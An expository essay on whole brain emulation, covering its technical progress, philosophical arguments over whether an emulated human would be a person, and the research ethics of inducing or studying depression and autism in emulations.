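# Studying depression and autism in emulated human brains: personhood, research ethics and misuse

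## What whole brain emulation is and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a particular brain into software. The software would reproduce the brain's causal workings in enough detail to behave, and perhaps feel, as the brain would. The running copy is called an emulation, and the biological person whose brain is scanned is called the donor. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and even the best models of worms and flies fall well short of emulation.

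Medical research is one reason to emulate a human brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a technical survey of the field, that clinicians see emulation as a way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments without the time and cost of trials in living subjects. Researchers could give an emulated patient with depression one drug, restore a copy saved before the dose, and try a different drug. But if that patient were a person, each trial would be an experiment on a human subject, whom the researchers could also duplicate, alter or delete.

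Clinical depression usually comes in episodes. A diagnosis under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and one must be low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. The other seven symptoms are changes in appetite or weight, disturbed sleep, slowed or agitated movement, tiredness, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, trouble concentrating, and thoughts of death or suicide.

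Autism is a lifelong condition that begins in early development. The same manual describes lasting difficulties in social communication and interaction, and restricted or repetitive behaviour, interests or routines, which can include unusual reactions to sound, light or touch. Autistic people differ enormously in how much support they need, and many of them regard autism as a way of being rather than an illness, so a "cure" is not clearly good the way relief from depression is. Clinicians diagnose both conditions from behaviour, history and what people say about themselves, and no brain scan or blood test can settle either diagnosis.

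Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be wronged. A person is a being with the full moral status of an ordinary adult human. Legal personhood is a separate concept, and the law also grants it to companies.

### From a brain to a program

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote the field's founding roadmap at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute after a 2007 workshop there. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) divides the work into three steps: scan a brain, reconstruct its structure from the scan, and run a model of it.

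Present scanning methods destroy the brain. Technicians preserve the dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. From the map and the images, modellers estimate what type each cell is and how it responds to its inputs. Then they run the model, giving it at least a rough body and surroundings to sense and act on.

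Zanichelli and colleagues add a step before the scan, recording the brain's activity while the animal is alive. Wiring alone does not determine how readily a neuron fires, or how strongly it acts on the next one across a synapse, the junction between them. The recordings help researchers estimate both properties and later check the model.

None of this requires understanding the brain as a whole. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know every component and local rule without learning how they produce consciousness or intelligence. Presumably the same is true of depression, so a laboratory could run a depressed emulation well before anyone could explain why it was depressed. The lack of an explanation would be a strong reason to experiment on it.

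A brain simulation is any computer model of brain activity, and most are far too coarse to copy an individual mind. Sandberg and Bostrom define the difference between simulating and emulating a brain mathematically. They describe a brain as having a state x(t), which changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and producing outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rule F, simulates the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. An emulation must therefore reproduce the brain's internal dynamics as well as its behaviour.

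Brains are probably chaotic, so tiny differences between an original and its copy would soon grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The copy would then behave in a way the original might have, though not necessarily the way it did.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up an answer. A true emulation would answer from the memory trace itself, or report that it had no such memory.

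### What would count as success

The roadmap sets out nine levels of success, and "brain emulation" in a headline can refer to almost any of them.

| Level | Name | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at some size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of a whole brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list combined |
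| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Basic activity typical of the species, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like the original brain's than any other's, with most memories and skills intact |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a particular social role, such as a job |
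| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | A true continuation of the original person |

Sandberg and Bostrom count the first three levels only as milestones, not as emulations. They largely set aside levels 6a to 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test, and say it is not obvious whether success at levels 4 and 5 would also achieve them.

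For psychiatric research, the important gap is between levels 5 and 6b. A good level 5 emulation of a depressed donor would move slowly, lose interest in things and report feeling worthless. Level 6b concerns whether the emulation feels anything, which also determines whether the experiment could hurt anyone.

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap makes several assumptions. One is physicalism, the view that everything about the mind depends on physical facts. They call it convenient rather than necessary, since some non-physicalist theories would also allow an emulation to have a mind. Level 6b requires multiple realizability, the view that the same mental state can occur in different physical materials. Sandberg and Bostrom also assume computability, which means that a computer can calculate what a brain does, or at least that anything it cannot calculate makes no difference to behaviour. Finally,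 they assume that scientists can understand the smallest modelled parts well enough, that it is possible to build a computer that can run the model, and that the model needs to include only the brain and some parts of the body.

The riskiest assumption is probably scale separation, the idea that an emulation can leave out everything below some level of detail. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following every atom, but they have no such shortcut for turbulent fluids. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this respect. In an informal poll at their workshop, most of the experts placed the cut-off somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters.

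Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list this as an open question. Nobody knows to what extent an emulation would need to include the brain's non-neuronal cells, particular proteins, or neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. Present models mostly omit neuromodulation, which is a problem for studying depression because most antidepressants act on serotonin or noradrenaline, both of which are neuromodulators.

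### Worm, fly, mouse, human

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. No one has yet recorded activity from that share of individual neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings in the worm *C. elegans* cover about half of the neurons.

That worm is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. A team under John White published its wiring in 1986 after some fifteen years of tracing: roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 direct electrical junctions and 2,000 connections to muscle. Forty years later, there is still no accepted emulation. The most advanced model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, BAAIWorm (2024), has 136 detailed neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, and it can zigzag towards a chemical much as a worm does. It does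 not reproduce the rest of the worm's behaviour, and no worm model includes neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the worm makes in over 300 varieties. In one experiment they report, researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head, measured how the signal travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons, and found that it often did not travel as expected from the wiring. Since a full wiring map has not been enough to emulate 300 neurons, it is unlikely to be enough for a human brain.

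Most of the recent news is about the fruit fly. On 3 September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, made with the Janelia research campus in Virginia, and described it as the largest brain map to date. The map has over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million synaptic connections, according to ilSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. Within days, hobbyists had connected simulations of the map to video games, and some onlookers worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Most of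 the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

The published research behind such models makes smaller claims, with better evidence. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues reported in *Nature* a model of the whole fly brain in which every neuron had identical settings. They set each connection's strength by multiplying its value in the wiring map by a single constant, found by trial and error. Switching on the sugar-sensing neurons in this crude model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding.

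Shiu, who is also an author of the 2025 survey, is a senior scientist at Eon Systems, a company that claims much more. It says it has connected an emulation of a fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a virtual body that walks, grooms and drinks. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes a co-founder who calls this a world first. However, the emulation is based on the 2024 model, and Eon had not released the new part, the link to the body, when The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared. Until outsiders can examine that link, the evidence for it is a company video. Even if the claim holds up, a brain whose neurons all share the same settings hardly reproduces the inner workings of one particular fly.

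A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece that anyone has mapped densely is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Simulations have covered far more neurons. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Its builders used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections rather than a scan of one animal, so it is a simulation and not a copy of a particular mouse's brain. It is intended for studying conditions such as epilepsy and Alzheimer's disease.

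In humans the work has barely begun. The usual estimate for the human brain is about 86 billion neurons (*O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*, Tempo.com), and common estimates of its synapses start at around a hundred trillion. The largest sample mapped at the level of synapses is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The images for a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Supercomputers have run networks approaching the size of the human brain, but these used simplified neurons and were meant to test the computers. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the shortage of data a more fundamental limit than the hardware, and expect neuron-by-neuron recording of whole mammalian brains to remain extremely hard for the foreseeable future.

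### What neuroscientists expect

In the autumn of 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked neuroscientists whether a dead, well-preserved brain could hold enough information to build an emulation from (*What are memories made of?*, 2025). They received 312 responses, 33 from researchers who publish on the physical traces of memory and 279 from presenters at a computational neuroscience conference. Of the 312 responses, 230 were complete.

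Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in synaptic strengths, rather than in molecular detail. Fewer (45.6%) thought it possible in principle to recover a specific memory from a static snapshot of the brain, even one that included its biomolecules, and 32.1% thought it was not.

Survey respondents then considered an ideally preserved brain, fixed with chemicals and stored cold. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Answers clustered around 75% and around 10%, so the median reflects disagreement more than shared uncertainty. The median chance that an emulation would reproduce the original animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded from that animal's brain cells beforehand. Respondents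 were judging the emulation's behaviour, which is close to level 5 in the roadmap, and not whether it would feel anything.

These numbers should be treated with some caution because only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the conference group responded, and some respondents described their answers as wild speculation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not especially attract uploading enthusiasts. Self-rated expertise in memory, preservation or modelling made no significant difference to the estimates for decoding memories from a preserved brain, but respondents who rated themselves more expert on memory storage showed a slight tendency to give lower odds of building an emulation from such a brain without earlier recordings.

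Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked when brains would be emulated. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, and a 10% chance of a human by 2075. Eon has said it plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

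## Arguments for and against treating an emulated human as a person

Most of the disagreement about whether an emulation would be a person is about whether it would be conscious, meaning that there would be something it is like to be the emulation, as there is something it is like to see red or feel low. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two opposing camps among philosophers. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a silicon brain with the right organisation would be conscious. Biological theorists think only living tissue can be conscious.

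Whether an emulation would be a person is a separate question from whether it would be the same person as its donor. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who survives his own scan, leaving the original, BioDave, and an upload, DigiDave. Chalmers is unsure whether an upload could ever count as the original person. But a person's identical twin is someone else too, and that does not make it acceptable to experiment on the twin. Research on a depressed emulation could likewise wrong the emulation, even if it were a new person and not the donor.

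### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers leans towards functionalism, and his main argument for it starts from an imaginary operation. A tiny robot attaches itself to one of a patient's neurons, learns how the neuron responds and what it connects to, and then takes its place, perhaps with a distant computer doing the work by radio. Other robots do the same until no biological neurons remain. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

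1. Each replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, so the patient's behaviour and the brain's overall organisation never change.
2. During the operation, consciousness either vanishes at a single step, fades over many steps, or stays.
3. It does not vanish at a single step, because one neuron, or one fragment of a neuron, is too small to separate a full mental life from none.
4. It does not fade, because the patient would then lose most of their experience while sincerely believing that nothing had changed.
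5. So it stays, and the fully replaced brain is conscious.
6. Consciousness therefore goes with organisation, and an emulation with the same organisation has it too.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program could have a mind, described much the same operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagined a patient going blind while hearing their own voice say, outside their control, that they could see a red object. Functionalists reply that nothing in such a brain could be thinking, in horror, "I'm going blind", because every part is doing what it would do in someone who sees normally.

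But people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Some patients who go blind after damage to the visual cortex insist they can see. Their mistake becomes obvious when they walk into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would make no mistakes. The comparison therefore weakens the fourth premise without refuting it. Chalmers accepts that it is logically possible for the operation to turn everyone into zombies. He thinks people with half-replaced friends and relatives would find this about as credible as the idea that people of another ethnicity are zombies.

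That may be a good prediction of what people would believe, but it depends on the half-replaced friends arriving first. Scanning currently destroys the brain, so the first emulated patient might appear before any intermediate cases have made people used to the idea.

The last premise addresses the common objection that a simulated brain would not be conscious, just as a simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet. Chalmers agrees about the rainstorm, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer is a matter of organisation. If the replacement argument works, being conscious is also a matter of organisation.

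### Computable neurons

Tyler Bancroft offered a shorter argument in 2013, which Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes:

1. Consciousness is a property or product of the brain.
2. The brain processes information through the combined activity of its cells, both neurons and glia.
3. These cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can represent them to any degree of precision.
4. A computer can solve the equations.
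5. So a computer can simulate a brain's activity to any degree of precision, and we must consider the possibility that the simulation is conscious.

Raindrops also obey the laws of physics, so the rainstorm objection works against Bancroft's argument unless he adds something like Chalmers's operation. The objection doesn't defeat his conclusion, because he asks only that people take the possibility of personhood seriously. That is less than a proof, but it may be enough to support a policy of caution.

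In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that nobody can perfectly model a system as complex as the human brain. Rapaport (2023) replies that they show this to be impossible only in practice, and only with present mathematical techniques, and that a useful model may not need to be perfect. This reply seems right, but accepting it means reading "any degree of precision" in Bancroft's premises as precision in principle, which a real laboratory might never reach.

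### From consciousness to moral status

Suppose an emulation is conscious. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) supplies the step to personhood with a principle against discriminating by substrate, meaning the material that a mind runs on:

1. If two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, and differ only in substrate, they have the same moral status.
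2. A successful emulation of an ordinary adult would have that adult's functions and conscious experience.
3. So it would have an ordinary adult's moral status, which makes it a person.

The first premise is hard to deny without making ethics arbitrary. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) defend a more general version, that two beings can differ in moral status only if they differ in some relevant way. They argue that only psychological and social properties matter directly, but leave open which ones. A follower of Kant might choose rationality, and a utilitarian the capacity for pleasure and pain. All four objections they consider assume the general principle and dispute whether an artificial mind could match a human one in every relevant way.

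Having the same conscious experience is one of the conditions in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle, so someone who agrees with Searle can accept the principle and still deny that any emulation meets that condition.

Another principle in Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* is that designing a being does not entitle a laboratory to do as it likes with that being. Bostrom also thinks there is a moral reason not to set up a mechanism that will harm someone who comes into existence later. A laboratory planning to start up a depressed emulation would be setting up such a mechanism.

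Daniel Lim applied this sort of reasoning to a real programme in 2014. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort, was building a platform for brain simulations, partly in order to study disease. His worry comes to this:

1. A brain model with the psychological capacities of a person is a person.
2. Some models on the project's platform might have those capacities.
3. It is wrong to experiment on persons without their consent, or to end their existence for convenience.
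4. So some of the planned experiments might be wrong, and so might simply switching the models off.

Lim's second premise was false of that project, which ended in 2023 without anything close to an emulated human. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that Kathinka Evers and Yadin Dudai, who worked on the project, had warned that knowledge was very limited and computing power insufficient. The rest of the argument applies to any successor that comes closer. According to The McGill Daily, when the neuroscientist Albert Gjedde asked the project's founder, Henry Markram, whether he would be allowed to turn off a simulation that became conscious, Markram answered that this was "a topic in the ethics part".

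### Searle and integrated information

Searle's case against emulated minds begins with his Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His replies convince people outside that he understands the language, but he understands none of it. Extended to emulation, the argument is:

1. A program only manipulates symbols according to formal rules.
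2. Manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding or experience, as the man in the room illustrates.
3. Brains produce minds through specific biological causal powers.
4. A computer running a brain model copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not those powers.
5. So an emulation has no mind, however well it talks.

One reply is that the man is only a component, and that the whole system of man, rules and symbols might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. The causal powers in the third premise are also a weak point. An imaginary critic in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) complains that Searle asserts their existence without explaining them. Chalmers adds that nobody knows how neurons could produce consciousness either, so the mystery is equally deep for both materials and gives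 no reason to favour one of them.

This last point shifts the burden of proof but does not meet it. Every being we are confident is conscious is alive, and there may be a difference between living beings and emulations that nobody has identified.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, gives a more precise reason for doubt:

1. Consciousness is integrated information: roughly, how far a physical system as a whole constrains its own past and future states, beyond what its parts do separately. The theory has a measure for this, written Φ (phi).
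2. Φ depends on the physical wiring of the machine, and the wiring of a conventional computer gives it very little, whatever program it runs.
3. So an emulation on a conventional computer has almost no consciousness, even if it behaves exactly as its donor would.

A supporter of the theory can accept most of Chalmers's operation, provided that each artificial neuron is a separate physical part wired up like the old one, but would object when a single computer takes over the work of all of them. On this view, the same emulation might be conscious on specially built brain-like chips and not on a rented server, even though it would plead for help in the same way on both.

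Critics find this hard to believe and also doubt the measure, Φ. Aaronson showed in 2014 that a simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain, and Tononi accepted the result but kept the theory. Two machines that behave the same way can differ in Φ, so questioning the emulation could not test the theory. If the theory is true, a laboratory could avoid hurting anyone by using ordinary computers, but relying on such a disputed theory would be a large risk.

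### Mandelbaum on missing chemistry

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, grants that the mind is physical and argues mainly from neuroscience:

1. A connectome omits neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, and hormones such as testosterone.
2. These chemicals change what neurons do and how people feel. A drug can bring on sleep or hallucinations while leaving the connectome as it was.
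3. So copying the connectome does not copy the mind.
4. Either the missing ingredient is biology itself, and no software is conscious, or it is some functional organisation below the level of the neuron, and an emulation needs far more detail, perhaps down to single molecules.
5. Either way, emulation is a much less promising project than its supporters believe.

Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory could still be true. His best evidence for it comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who relies on a classic vision experiment. People briefly see twelve letters in three rows of four. If the experimenter then points to any one row, they can name three or four letters from it, but if asked for everything they saw, they still name only three or four. Block infers that they experienced all twelve letters but could use only a few. That would be a problem for the global workspace theory,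 a leading functionalist account, which equates being conscious with being available to processes such as reasoning and speech. Other researchers dispute Block's interpretation because viewers might have only a vague impression of most of the letters until the experimenter points to a row.

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote a book about a society of emulations, replied in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems* that nearly everyone in the field already expected to need detail from inside the neuron. The workshop poll in the 2008 roadmap supports his claim. One of Mandelbaum's former students answered in the comments that Hanson had skipped the argument about vision. The student added that Mandelbaum expects a copy of the connectome alone to behave differently from its donor, perhaps like "a sickly sloth" when the donor was energetic.

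Mandelbaum's dilemma rules out personhood for all emulations only if biology is essential. If emulations merely need more detail, one that includes it could be a person, though it would arrive later. Either way, his argument undermines the claim that copying a patient's wiring puts the patient in the computer. He is less worried about the lack of a body, which he thinks a simulated environment could largely make up for. Zanichelli and colleagues treat that as unsettled, because nobody knows whether a generic body would be enough or whether an emulation would need its donor's own proportions and biochemistry.

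### Aaronson on backups

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, suggests a way to assign moral status to emulations without deciding whether they are conscious:

1. Killing is wrong because it irreversibly destroys something valuable that is hard or impossible to replace.
2. Deleting an emulation that has a backup destroys nothing irreplaceable.
3. So deleting it is at worst like damaging property, whereas deleting the last copy should count as murder.

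Biological people, unlike emulations, might be impossible to copy exactly. Quantum mechanics forbids making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state (the no-cloning theorem), so if a person's choices depend on microscopic details of that kind, no backup of a living brain could be exact. Aaronson is himself sceptical of this picture and treats it as an open scientific question. He also thinks that even a program that passed for human in conversation would look "crude and automaton-like" to someone able to read and copy its code. But a human brain might look the same under a good enough scanner, so this impression may depend more on the observer's tools than on the mind being observed.

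The first premise covers loss but not suffering. Restoring a backup does not help the copy that spent the past month depressed, and that copy's memories of the month disappear with it. Sandberg told Live Science, for *Uploading the Mind*, that death is bad for several connected reasons, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience, and that a restored emulation would have gone through only a partial death. If he is right, Aaronson's rule could make some deletions less serious without making it any more acceptable to hurt the emulation first. *Replication Ethics* (2017) also treats it as a puzzle how much several running copies of one mind should count, even assuming that every copy is conscious.

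### Assuming the most

Researchers may have to decide how to treat an emulation long before philosophers agree on whether it is a person. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes that until then they follow the principle of assuming the most, which means treating an emulation as if it could have the same mental properties as its original. An emulated mouse or human would therefore get the care due to its original.

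Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain systems out of the model. This could work well for a study of memory, but a study of depression has to include the depressed state in the emulation.

The principle also needs to specify which models it covers. Sandberg recalls switching off his office computer one evening and wondering whether he had just killed the neural network running on it. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he was squashing underfoot. A human emulation would be an easy case at the other extreme, but partial models, such as a simulated piece of cortex, are harder to judge.

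Assuming too little about an emulation's moral status could be terrible for it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, warned that the first conscious machines would probably have many kinds of mental deficits, suffer from them, and have nobody to speak for them on any ethics committee. Chomanski compares an emulation's dependence on its makers to a small child's, though the emulation could have an adult's mind and might remain dependent for its whole existence.

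Protecting an emulation that feels nothing also harms people, because it delays treatments for patients who certainly do feel something. The harm could extend beyond patients. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds whose claims to resources could be stronger than any human's, partly because people could mass-produce them. If a society honoured such claims on behalf of software with no experiences, it would take resources from people without benefiting anyone.

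### A thousand months of depression

A simple calculation shows how the two risks trade off. Suppose a laboratory runs a depressed emulation 1,000 separate times for 30 days each, and that the chance that it is sentient is 10%. The expected harm is the chance of sentience, times the number of runs, times their length:

0.10 × 1,000 × 30 = 3,000 days of depression

The expected total of 3,000 days of depression is a little over eight years. This counts each run in full, which some philosophers would dispute if the runs were identical. Because the same unknown fact applies to every run, there is a 90% chance that nobody suffers and a 10% chance of 30,000 days of depression, about 82 years. Anyone especially keen to avoid the worst case will want to count the harm as more than 3,000 days.

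Now suppose the runs have a 1% chance of producing a treatment that spares 10,000 patients 30 days of depression each, and that no other method would find it. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 10,000 × 30, or 3,000 days, which exactly matches the harm. With a benefit of *B* days, the break-even chance of sentience is *B* divided by 30,000. All these inputs are invented, but changing them shows how sensitive the verdict is:

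| Chance of sentience | Expected days of depression | If giving up the runs forgoes 300 days of relief | If it forgoes 3,000 days | If it forgoes 30,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 | Benefit is larger | Benefit is larger | Benefit is larger |
| 1% | 300 | Equal | Benefit is larger | Benefit is larger |
| 10% | 3,000 | Harm is larger | Equal | Benefit is larger |
| 50% | 15,000 | Harm is larger | Harm is larger | Benefit is larger |
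| 100% | 30,000 | Harm is larger | Harm is larger | Equal |

The bottom right-hand cell shows the limits of this method. The emulation there is certainly sentient, yet the benefits and harms still balance. By this method, slightly better odds of a cure would justify putting somebody through a thousand months of depression for other people's benefit. Research ethics does not allow this with living people who have not consented, however large the benefit, and if the emulation is a person, the same rule should presumably protect it. The calculation can therefore give researchers a good reason to cancel the experiment if the harms outweigh the benefits, but it cannot give them permission to run it.

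A laboratory also cannot choose its row and column independently. A crude model is unlikely to be sentient, but it is also unlikely to reveal much about antidepressants. Making it more faithful to the donor's brain raises both probabilities. A researcher who claims that the emulation is realistic enough to stand in for patients, but has almost no chance of feeling anything, is relying on Searle or integrated information theory being right.

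### What an emulation's report of pain is worth

Sandberg thinks that a human emulation's answers to questions such as "are you in pain?" would finally give philosophers some relevant information. A chatbot's answers are much less informative because it learns from enormous amounts of human writing, including many descriptions of pain, and can produce a moving description whether or not it feels any. When a donor says "it hurts", the words come at the end of a chain of events in the brain that begins with whatever pain is, and a good emulation would reproduce the whole chain.

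But a good emulation would say the same thing even if it felt nothing. Hanson points out that it would claim to feel by definition, because it behaves as its donor would. A respondent quoted in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, made a similar point about attitudes to uploading. A faithful emulation of an enthusiast would remain enthusiastic, while one of a sceptic would be unhappy to learn that it was an emulation.

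So the report is mainly evidence that the copy is faithful. Suppose the researchers start 20% sure that the copy is faithful and 50% sure that a faithful copy would feel anything. If unfaithful copies feel nothing, the chance of sentience is 0.2 × 0.5, the 10% used in the example. The emulation then describes its low mood in detail, in the donor's own manner, and mentions facts about the donor's past that nobody had told the researchers. They become 90% sure that the copy is faithful. The chance of sentience rises to 45%, and the expected harm of the thousand runs rises from 3,000 days to 13,500.

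Further reports could never raise the figure above 50%, because the remaining doubt is about whether functionalism is true, and the emulation can't settle that any better than anyone else can. The reports would also be much weaker evidence if the researchers had adjusted the model until it talked like a depressed patient, because its words would then be as much a product of imitation as a chatbot's are.

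## Would an emulation have human mental illness?

A sentient emulation would still be of little use to psychiatry if it could not become ill in the way people do. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue that it could. One is a philosopher in Kraków and the other a psychiatrist in London, and they found that earlier work on emulation had hardly touched the subject. Their argument is short:

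1. All mental functions are functions of the brain.
2. The human brain is prone to mental disorder.
3. An emulation, by definition, copies the functions of one particular human brain.
4. So the emulation is as prone to mental disorder as that brain.

They consider emulations of healthy donors at level 5 or above on the 2008 roadmap. They use the DSM-5 definition of mental disorder: a clinically significant disturbance in someone's thinking, emotional control or behaviour that reflects an underlying dysfunction.

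The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is true by the definition of "emulation". If a donor could become depressed and the program could not, the program would not be a complete emulation. The argument is therefore about a finished technology. The first human models that a laboratory runs may be incomplete in ways that affect mental illness. For instance, they may reproduce the donor's memories accurately but model serotonin incorrectly. Krzanowski and Krzanowski accept that their conclusion might fail if any of the roadmap's assumptions turned out to be false.

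They also treat every level from 5 upwards as reproducing the donor's subjective states, which the roadmap reserves for level 6b. Someone can therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that a depressed emulation would suffer.

The evidence cited for the second premise comes from surveys. About 21% of American adults had a mental illness in 2020, and roughly one person in four in England has a mental health problem in any given year. That is plenty of evidence about human brains in general, but a laboratory would emulate one particular brain. In twin studies, genes account for a little over a third of the variation in people's risk of depression, and each person's own experiences account for most of the rest. An emulation would start with its donor's risk, which could be well above or below the average.

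### What depression needs from a body

The first premise is harder to assess. Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention but set aside the objection that the mind depends on the whole body. They also follow the roadmap in letting an emulation omit the brain's control of bodily functions. This might be harmless in a study of arithmetic, but two of the nine symptoms of depression, disturbed sleep and changes in appetite, involve the brain's regulation of the body.

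The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, helps control sleep and appetite and starts the hormonal response to stress. Its signals pass through the pituitary gland to the adrenal glands above the kidneys, which release cortisol. Cortisol normally acts on the brain to reduce the stress response, but in many severely depressed patients this feedback works poorly and cortisol stays high. Excess cortisol can also precede depression. People with Cushing's syndrome, whose bodies are exposed to too much cortisol, often become depressed, and many improve when treatment lowers it.

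Immune signals can have a similar effect. When doctors treated hepatitis C with interferon-alpha, a protein that immune cells release during infections, about a quarter of the patients became depressed. Insomnia raises the risk of a later episode, yet keeping depressed patients awake all night lifts the mood of about half of them, usually until they next sleep. The evidence about the gut is weaker. Depressed people have somewhat different gut bacteria on average, and rats given those bacteria behave in ways that resemble depression, but nobody has shown that gut bacteria are a major cause of the illness in people.

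None of this refutes the first premise, because the body could cause a depression that consists entirely of brain activity, much as a drug can cause a hallucination. But it does mean that an emulated brain needs bodily signals, and somebody has to decide what they should be. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) includes "an adequate virtual or real embodiment" in its description of emulation, but a body that is adequate for walking around a virtual room might be inadequate for emulating depression.

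Suppose that a donor's depression came from Cushing's syndrome, and that the laboratory gave the emulation a standard body with normal cortisol. The emulation might get better within weeks, and the researchers might credit whatever drug they were testing. A body that supplied no immune or gut signals at all could make a healthy donor's emulation ill, perhaps with an illness that no patient has ever had. Control over the body would also have scientific advantages, because researchers could hold cortisol steady and change only sleep, which is very hard to do with a living patient.

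### Inherited illness, later illness and faults

An emulation could have a mental illness because its donor had one. Krzanowski and Krzanowski leave this case out as too obvious to be informative, but it is the one psychiatric researchers would care about most, and the illness might not carry over. Ketamine can lift a depressive episode within hours, so at least part of what sustains an episode must be able to change quickly. A scan that recorded the brain's wiring but not its chemistry might miss that part, and the emulation could then remember being depressed without still being depressed.

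Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose judging emulations by giving them the same tests of memory, language, movement and other functions as their donors. A good emulation's results should match the donor's, so if the donor had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. By this standard, an emulation of a severely depressed donor would be a failure if it was cheerful.

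One way to keep an emulation from inheriting mental illness is to choose a healthy donor. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) propose choosing the first donor from volunteers with a long record of well-being and rejecting anyone who deviates significantly from normal behaviour. They propose this for safety, because they expect the first emulation to become far more intelligent than any human. Their rule would probably exclude people with severe depression, and perhaps many autistic people. Psychiatric researchers who followed it would have only healthy emulations, so they would have to make them ill to study illness.

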